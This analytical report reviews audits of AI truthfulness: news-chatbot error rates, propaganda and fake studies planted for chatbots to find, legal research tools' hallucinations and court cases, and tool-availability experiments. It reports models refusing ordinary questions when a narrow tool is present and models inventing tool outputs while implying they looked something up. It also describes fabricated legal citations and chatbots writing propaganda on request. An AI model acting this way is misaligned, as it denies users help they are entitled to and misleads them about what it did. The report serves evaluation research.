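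The error rates listed by The Decoder range from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered 30 prompts. Claude's 10% would then be 3 errors in 30, and the one-sided upper bound used for certificates would be about 24%. The real uncertainty is larger, because several prompts concern the same claim.

The mix of prompts also affects what the rate means. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, some prompts imitate an innocent user, some assume the claim is true, and some imitate a "malign actor" who wants to produce propaganda. NewsGuard defends this mix on the grounds that all three kinds of user exist. But a chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed to refuse a harmful task, which is different from misinforming someone who wants the truth. If the three kinds of prompt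 had error rates of 15%, 30% and 60%, the average would be 35%, but only the 15% would apply to an innocent user.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

A year later, NewsGuard helped the American public broadcaster NPR run a test without the malign prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots with internet access and four search engines all 30 questions.

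An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. An answer that met only some of these conditions was "muddled". For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't warn that it had found no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

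To compare chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed least often, followed by search engines, and the AI-written summaries above the search results failed most often. This standard is lenient to both chatbots and search engines, because a search page passes with one good link among several bad ones, and a chatbot passes with one late caveat.

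Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. However, Google showed a summary for all but three queries and Bing for fewer than half, so the two results cover different sets of queries.

The chatbots' success rate doesn't mean that they had improved since NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Some of the stories were seven months old, so journalists had had time to publish corrections that a search could find. NewsGuard tests claims while they are spreading, which it cites as one reason later attempts to repeat its audits produce different results. Google objected that NPR's queries were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. This is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as an everyday error rate, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between products given the same questions.

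Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating a false story, however. In August 2026 Full Fact reported how models had answered its questions about AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal quarrels. Several repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about it. Full Fact counted 39 major errors, but this is a total rather than a rate, so the figure can't be compared with NPR's or NewsGuard's percentages.

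### Ordinary news questions graded by journalists

The largest audit of this kind used ordinary questions instead of false stories. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant 30 shared questions in 14 languages. Some added their own questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers. Journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions, and the main figures come from these.

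| Share of answers with a significant problem | All four | Gemini | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 76% | 30–37% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 15–24% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% |

The widely quoted 45% includes answers with missing sources, missing context or opinions presented as facts, so it is not a rate of false answers. Gemini's sourcing problems raised the figure considerably, though the assistants were about equally accurate. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant quotation errors, including invented quotes.

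Outdated information was a common error. In late May 2025, several assistants answered that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made this error and gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

The choice of questions affected the results here too. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

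The assistants rarely declined. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, which fits NewsGuard's finding that refusals had almost disappeared.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a larger drop than chance alone would explain. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. Most of the assistants in the first round were paid versions, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

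Two features of the design limit how well the figures describe normal use. The testers asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users do and which gave the assistants an extra way to fail. The graders also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. However, the graders published many of the answers they faulted, along with their reasons, so readers can judge those cases themselves.

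The EBU does not appear to have published a newer audit. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures describe models that are now well over a year old.

### Same-day news in six languages

A newer test is larger but relies on automatic scoring. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026. The stories came from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Six search-enabled models answered each question.

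Four of the models were right more than 90% of the time, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On a separate day's questions, the models' combined accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when they had no answer options to choose from.

All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They often found an English page on the same subject with different details. One question was about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi article put at 7% and English-language sources at 10% to 12%. The models followed the English sources and were marked wrong. The researchers sent every query from the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

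As that example also shows, an answer counts as accurate in this test if it matches the BBC article, even if the model never saw the article and another source is closer to the truth. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 32.7% of the errors to using a related source with different details, 38.8% to failing to find an adequate source, and only 3.3% to misreading the right source. Some of the answers based on a related source may have been faithful to it, and a few may even have been factually correct.

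Suzgun and colleagues also ran the English questions with search off, and accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Grok 4 lost the most, with its error rate rising from about 3% to 49% (from 0.8 to 12.2 of each day's 25 questions). A certificate limiting errors to 5% on this kind of question would no longer hold if someone switched search off.

Even the scores without search overstate what the models knew. They averaged about 57%, which a model could also score by knowing 46% of the answers and guessing the rest at random from five options. On the other hand, the format did not let the models decline to answer, as they might in ordinary use.

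For four of the models, the researchers then altered a detail in each of 100 English questions. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, but one of the answer options was the article's description of the nine victims. The models could also choose "insufficient information to answer".

| Model | Right on ordinary questions, all languages | Right on altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
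|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

Claude identified the false detail far more often than it chose the right option. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to a failure to recover the true facts after spotting the error, but the scoring may be partly responsible. They also describe the accuracy score as an abstention rate. If "insufficient information" was the only right choice, a model that explained the mistake and then picked the closest option would have scored zero, even though a reader would have seen the explanation. Scoring accounts less well for GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

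These results may not match what users of the public apps see. Suzgun and colleagues meant to test the systems the public uses, but they sent their questions through the companies' developer interfaces. OpenAI and Google rejected Full Fact's findings on the same grounds.

### Planted stories

Some of the false stories that chatbots repeat come from people who may be targeting chatbots. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) cites an American Sunlight Project count of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024.

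In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". He had not, but six of the ten repeated the story, which The Decoder traces to the Pravda network. Blocking the network's sites may not be enough to keep its stories out of answers. Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site.

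Researchers disagree about how often this happens and why. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots in two countries. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in each country, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while doubting or disputing the claim.

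All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or to narrow questions written to match Pravda stories. None came from prompts about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations result from a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little, rather than from deliberate seeding or "grooming". An article on the website Lawfare argues instead that state propaganda outlets often imitate real media mainly to get false claims into AI models.

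The two explanations are compatible. When someone invents a detailed story, nobody else has written about it, so a search for it finds mostly the invention. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. The pattern of citations they found is good evidence that the network has not changed how chatbots answer questions about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against the idea that pages are planted for a search tool to find, since such pages would appear mainly in answers to narrow questions. Neither their 5%, which comes from only 13 prompts, nor NewsGuard's 33% is a rate for ordinary use.

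The motive still matters for a certificate because a propagandist can fill a data void with new pages the week after a chatbot passes the test, while an accidental void might stay roughly the same size between tests.

In a 2024 medical experiment, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg deliberately invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review (Tangermann, *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*). Chatbots then presented the disease as real, although the fakery was obvious, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

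*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake studies in a paper in *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a chatbot that looked for confirmation could have found a peer-reviewed article. Two fake papers were enough to spread the invention because nobody else had ever used the word "bixonimania".

Planted pages probably affect few everyday questions. In NPR's test, which focused on stories that states had spread, AI answers mostly cited state-linked media about as often as ordinary search results did. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or good coverage of those stories may have been scarcer. A working paper by Morgan Wack, which NPR also describes, found more errors on subjects where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

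### Finding the part that failed

Audits of public products can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, because the products run with the real search index, the company's filters and whatever is on the web that day. But auditors usually can't tell which part caused an error. Copilot's answer about the pope cited a Wikipedia page and gave the date of Francis's death, so the model had probably received current information and misused it. Gemini made the same mistake without citing anything, so its answer doesn't show which step failed. The journalists' accuracy grades don't distinguish the two cases.

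These audits also cannot show what the same model would have answered without search, unless the auditors also test it with search turned off. Suzgun and colleagues could test both conditions because they used developer interfaces, which made their test less like public use.

Companies can also change a product in response to an audit. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Anyone repeating the test with those queries would record fewer failures, even if Bing still made the same mistakes on new stories. To tell whether a product has improved, an auditor therefore needs new questions of similar difficulty. Keeping the difficulty constant is hard, as NewsGuard's results show: they rose from 20% to 35% in a single month.

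## Legal research tools and fabricated citations in court filings

Companies that sell search-enabled legal tools have themselves advertised something close to a truthfulness certificate. Legal arguments rely on earlier court decisions, so a fabricated citation can damage a client's case and get the lawyer fined. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest American legal research companies, sell tools that retrieve decisions, statutes or commentary from their own databases before answering.

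*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected the companies' claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, claimed its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", according to LawNext (2024).

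### Expert grading of three tools

To test these claims, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not choose them to suit the results. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as whether a rule was still in force. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false assumption, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

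The researchers graded every answer by hand, using their own legal expertise. They distinguished false statements of law from true statements with citations that do not support them, and illustrated the difference with a question about a constitutional right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
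| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

"Grounded" is a stricter standard than "faithful". An answer that accurately repeats a decision from the wrong state, or a decision that a higher court has since overruled, is faithful to its source but still counts as a hallucination.

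Magesh and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. The last column of the table below leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

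Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of the full body of cases and statutes.

A fourth reviewer regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. That much disagreement could shift the rates by a few points, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more room for a mistake. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, the share of its answers with an error would rise from 21% to about 31%, so length explains part of the gap but not all of it.

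The researchers also tested GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without retrieval. The tool's hallucination rate was only 10 percentage points lower, partly because it answered fewer questions. When it answered, its answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate and made retrieval look more helpful than it was.

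### Real cases, wrong law

Magesh and colleagues list 20 hallucinations from the three tools, and only one involves an invented text, a paragraph that Westlaw added to the federal bankruptcy rules. The other 19 misdescribe real law. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a rule allowing police to search a car for a driver's missing identification as good law, and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

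The tools display the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often infer why an answer was hallucinated. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
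| Reasoned wrongly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |

In Kale's test on simple facts, misuse of a good source caused only about 15% of Claude Haiku's errors. Legal decisions are harder to use because they also describe the losing side's arguments, the lower court's ruling and rules that no longer apply. For example, Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. A model's low error rate on simple facts with search is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be in legal research.

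An apparent safeguard in Westlaw's tool may have made errors harder to catch. The tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter would raise citation precision by removing the bad citation, but it would leave the false statement in the answer without the warning flag.

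### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext pointed out that Dahn's "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had tested the wrong product, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Stanford replied that the company had refused its requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

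In a reply that Thomson Reuters published, Dahn argued that the study included questions of a kind that customers rarely or never ask. He said the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the companies claimed. But the tools were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions, which are probably the least typical of lawyers' work, so leaving those questions out would make the results worse. If Thomson Reuters' own figure is right, about one answer in ten is still inaccurate, which fits "nearly zero" only if "hallucination" means citing a case that does not exist.

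LexisNexis also cited internal data showing a much lower rate, and it released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, just after the test. LexisNexis then launched Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched a new CoCounsel in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises caution in applying the study today. It also quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the companies disputed the method but did not publish independent tests of their own.

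The 17% and 33% hallucination rates are therefore poor estimates for the current products, and the sample was small even for estimating the old products' rates. If the 202 questions had been a random sample of lawyers' questions, an evaluator could have certified with 95% confidence only that Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate was below about 22%.

### A randomised trial with law students

Lawyers can correct a tool's mistakes before using its answer, so their finished work may have a lower error rate than the tool. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools with law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The students completed six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Vincent AI (which retrieves legal sources), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (without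 retrieval), or no AI.

LawNext (2025) reported that 127 students took part and that both tools substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports 137 students in the journal version. The journal abstract also reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the assignments.

Invented material was rare. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which made Vincent at the time, reports 11 hallucinations with o1-preview, and fewer with Vincent than with no AI. If all 127 students finished all six assignments and the three groups were equal, each group produced about 254 pieces of work, and o1-preview's rate was about one hallucination for every 23 pieces.

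According to the press release, Vincent hallucinated even less than the students did unaided. That difference can only be a handful of cases if the worst group had 11, and the journal abstract includes only the weaker claim that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The trial was also too small to show that any tool is free of hallucinations, because even a group with none in 254 pieces would have an upper bound of about 1.2% on its hallucination rate.

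The comparison between Vincent and o1-preview doesn't isolate retrieval either, because the products also differ in other ways, including how they reason. Measuring retrieval alone would have required a group using Vincent with its legal database switched off.

### How cases enter the court database

Court records show some of the errors that remain when a document reaches a judge. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

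*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a case only if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

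Most recorded cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* puts their share at 60% of the American cases, citing an analysis by LawDistrict. Of the 3,609 individual errors in that analysis, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

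### A brief drafted with a legal research product

The records also include products backed by a legal database. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer Steven Howe filed two briefs in an appeal against a prison sentence. The judges became suspicious because the file name of the main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Every authority in the passages they questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in their cited sources. The briefs also misdescribed two of the court's earlier decisions. In one, the court had upheld a stiffer sentence for a defendant's leading role in a crime, but Howe's brief claimed the court had reversed it.

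Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then spent six hours adding to the draft but did not properly check it. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. It ruled that citing real authorities did not excuse the false quotations. It also pointed to Magesh and colleagues' study to warn that tools from trusted companies make mistakes too.

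The court in *Farris* did not establish whether CoCounsel searched any case law while writing the draft, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of a retrieval-based tool hallucinating. CoCounsel may have relied only on the uploaded documents and what its model had learned in training. If so, the false quotations would be closed-book errors, even though lawyers buy the product for its database. A certificate based on research questions, where the tool searches, would not cover a drafting feature that doesn't.

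### Why the database cannot give an error rate

A case reaches the database only after several things have happened, which can be written as

$$\text{recorded cases}=N\times e\times u\times d$$

Charlotin's database gives only the product of four quantities. *N* is the number of court filings people write with AI, and *e* is the share of them in which the tool puts false material. Of those errors, *u* is the share that nobody removes before filing, and *d* is the share of the remaining ones that a court notices and discusses in a decision Charlotin finds.

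Charlotin recorded 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, but tool error rates that differ by a factor of five could each produce about that many. If people wrote 100,000 filings with AI, the tools erred in 5% of them, half of the errors survived checking, and 15% of the surviving errors reached the database, there would be 375 cases. There would also be 375 if people wrote a million filings, the tools erred in 1% of them, a quarter of the errors survived checking, and the same 15% reached the database.

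The mix of errors in the database is probably skewed too. A judge's clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real decision to see that a brief misdescribes it. Misdescribed cases are the main type of error in Magesh and colleagues' examples, so the database probably misses many of the mistakes that retrieval-based tools make. The share of cases noticed also varies by country. Vaquill AI reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026 were American, and Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there.

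Even the trend is uncertain. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but more careful checking by lawyers or delays in finding cases would also lower the counts.

Those delays look substantial. The database contained 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Subtracting the 1,390 cases for 2026 from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, as seems likely, Charlotin added about 250 of these after mid-December, increasing the number of pre-2026 cases by more than a third. Similar late additions could erase much of the 19% fall between the first and third quarters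 of 2026.

### What became of the guarantee

The expert grading and the student trial both favour retrieval over a model answering from memory. In *Farris*, as in most of Magesh and colleagues' examples, the sources were real but the claims about them were false. Across the court records as a whole, however, invented cases make up more than half of the errors. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers, who may well have used general chatbots, so the records are not evidence against retrieval.

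The sources disagree most about how common errors are. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers, the trial found few in students' work, and Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". All three could be right, because they measured different things. Magesh and colleagues counted any false statement or misleading citation in an unedited answer. The students in the trial used newer tools than those Magesh and colleagues tested, and could correct their work before submitting it. Charlotin sees only the cases that courts report.

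The advertised guarantee covers only linked citations. After the first test, LexisNexis stated that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". It uses "linked" for citations that the user can click through to the source, and a citation without a link is one the company could not validate. Thomson Reuters warns on its tool's home page that the tool can produce inaccuracies. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) proposed replacing the word "hallucinations" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often use "hallucinations" only for fabrications.

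LexisNexis's promise could serve as a certificate against fabricated citations if outsiders could test it. It does not cover whether the linked case supports the answer or is still good law. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in every answer.

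## Experiments that add an unneeded tool, remove a tool or break it

Nobody can tell whether the false quotations in the *Farris* briefs came from search or from the model's memory. Experimenters avoid this problem by controlling which tools a model has and what they return. Their results matter for every search-enabled product, because these products answer some questions without searching. The model may decide it doesn't need to search, or the search service may be down.

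### Tools the question does not need

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool does harm just by being available, which Kale's counts couldn't show. They chose ten subjects, gave each one a narrow tool and wrote 50 pairs of questions per subject. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as a question about the current weather in Paris. The other needed only general knowledge of the same subject, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

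Six models answered the general-knowledge questions once with no tool and once with the tool available, and were not told whether to use it. They got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% right with it. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers added an instruction about tools.

| Model | Right, no tool | Right, tool available | Called the tool | Right, tool available and instruction added |
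|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Unnecessary calls may explain much of Llama's loss, but they can't explain Flash-Lite's. Flash-Lite failed on 383 of the 500 questions and called a tool on only 39, so at least 344 of its failures happened without a call. For example, it could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when the weather tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

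That reply is a refusal and misstates what the model can do, but it contains no false statement about anemometers. The grader recorded only whether each response contained the right answer, so the failure rates combine refusals with wrong answers. If most of the failures were refusals, a certificate that limits false answers could still hold after a narrow tool is added. A certificate that also sets a minimum share of questions answered would no longer hold, at least for the four models that lost many answers.

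Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's function as a boundary on what they may discuss. They add that losses are largest in subjects where the question comes closest to the tool's function. Indefinite integrals fit this account, since the tool computed definite integrals and the median model got only 37% of the questions right. Measurement is an exception. Its tool converted units, and one question asked how many metres are in a kilometre, yet the median was 91%, the highest of the ten subjects. A call to the converter would return that answer, which may be why having the tool did less harm.

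Earlier use of the tool in the same conversation also changed the results. When the tool became available, the models got 1,056 questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. After a successful call on a different question, they answered 410 of these correctly but lost 232 other right answers. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers asked each question only once per condition. Still, results from fresh conversations may not apply to long ones.

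The added instruction tells the model that tools are optional and do not limit the questions it may answer. It is four sentences long, although Paturi and colleagues describe it as one. Adding it raised the combined score from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. On questions that did need the tool, Llama rose from 35.0% to 87.2% and Flash-Lite from 78.8% to 95.8%, but the other four models got worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Because an instruction this short can change results so much, a certificate has to specify the instructions used.

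Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models tested, graded all the answers in the experiment, including its own. Each model had a single narrow tool, whereas a web search tool can look up almost anything, so a model has less reason to treat search as a limit on its answers. The 35-point drop is probably a poor estimate of what adding search would do.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found smaller losses for several newer models. They gave each model school mathematics problems without tools, eight times per problem, and called a problem easy for a model if it succeeded at least four times. When tools became available, accuracy on the easy problems fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 98.0% to 86.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy rose slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 71.0% to 72.8%. On the hard problems, tools raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 11.9% to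 62.9%. Kale found the same pattern with search.

Zeng and colleagues seem to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. If so, problems that a model solved by luck would count as easy, and its accuracy on them would tend to fall in the next run, with or without tools. A second run without tools would measure this effect, which is probably too small to explain Gemini's 11-point fall.

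Standard tests of tool use can miss these losses because they check only whether a model leaves an irrelevant tool alone. Zeng and colleagues report that leading models averaged 80.2% on such a test. Flash-Lite left the unneeded tool alone 92.2% of the time in the other experiment, so it would have scored well even though it failed three questions in four. Paturi and colleagues therefore want every test of a model with tools to include the same questions without tools.

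An available search tool may change a model's answer even when the model decides not to search. For questions that a search-enabled product answers without searching, the closed-book error rate is therefore only an estimate until someone tests those questions with the tool switched on.

### Tools the model needs but does not have

Some questions can't be answered without a tool, and a truthful model that lacks the tool has to admit that it can't answer. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) took 296 tools from an existing safety test and had GPT-4o write a question for each that only that tool could answer. One was "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" They then withheld the tool, giving the model being tested no tools at all in one test and an irrelevant one in another, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

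A language model judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the tested model invented a tool, often along with its output, or tried to use the irrelevant tool.

| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
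| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The no-tools column is more relevant to truthfulness, because a pointless calculator call may not mislead anyone. An invented clock reading is worse than an ordinary wrong answer, since the user has reason to think the model looked up the time.

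The training that raised Qwen2.5's rate of invention without tools from 34.8% to 90.2% also raised its score on a separate test with working tools, from 13.6% to 23.5%. A developer who tested the model only with its tools present would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in invention. The model's ability to follow instructions hardly changed, so the training had not simply damaged it.

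Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is closely associated with the inventions. Training on mathematics problems without tools also increased them. But the comparison between the two tool-trained versions doesn't isolate reasoning. The version that reasoned first also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so it may have invented more tools because it had learned tool use more thoroughly. The evidence from switching reasoning on is also weak when no tools are available. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between 4.1% and 5.4% is four responses out of 296.

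The choice of model mattered more than the reasoning setting. When given no tools, Qwen3-8B invented them about one eighth as often as Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from an earlier generation. Instructions reduced the inventions only slightly. Training the model to prefer honest responses reduced them more but made the model considerably less useful.

All these models are small and old by current standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar test of Claude models. Its 500 prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tools. A model fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that it used a tool. Opus 4.8 did best among the models compared, but Anthropic shows the rates only in a chart. Anthropic also built the test from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, so the comparison is biased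 against Opus 4.6 and none of the rates describes ordinary use.

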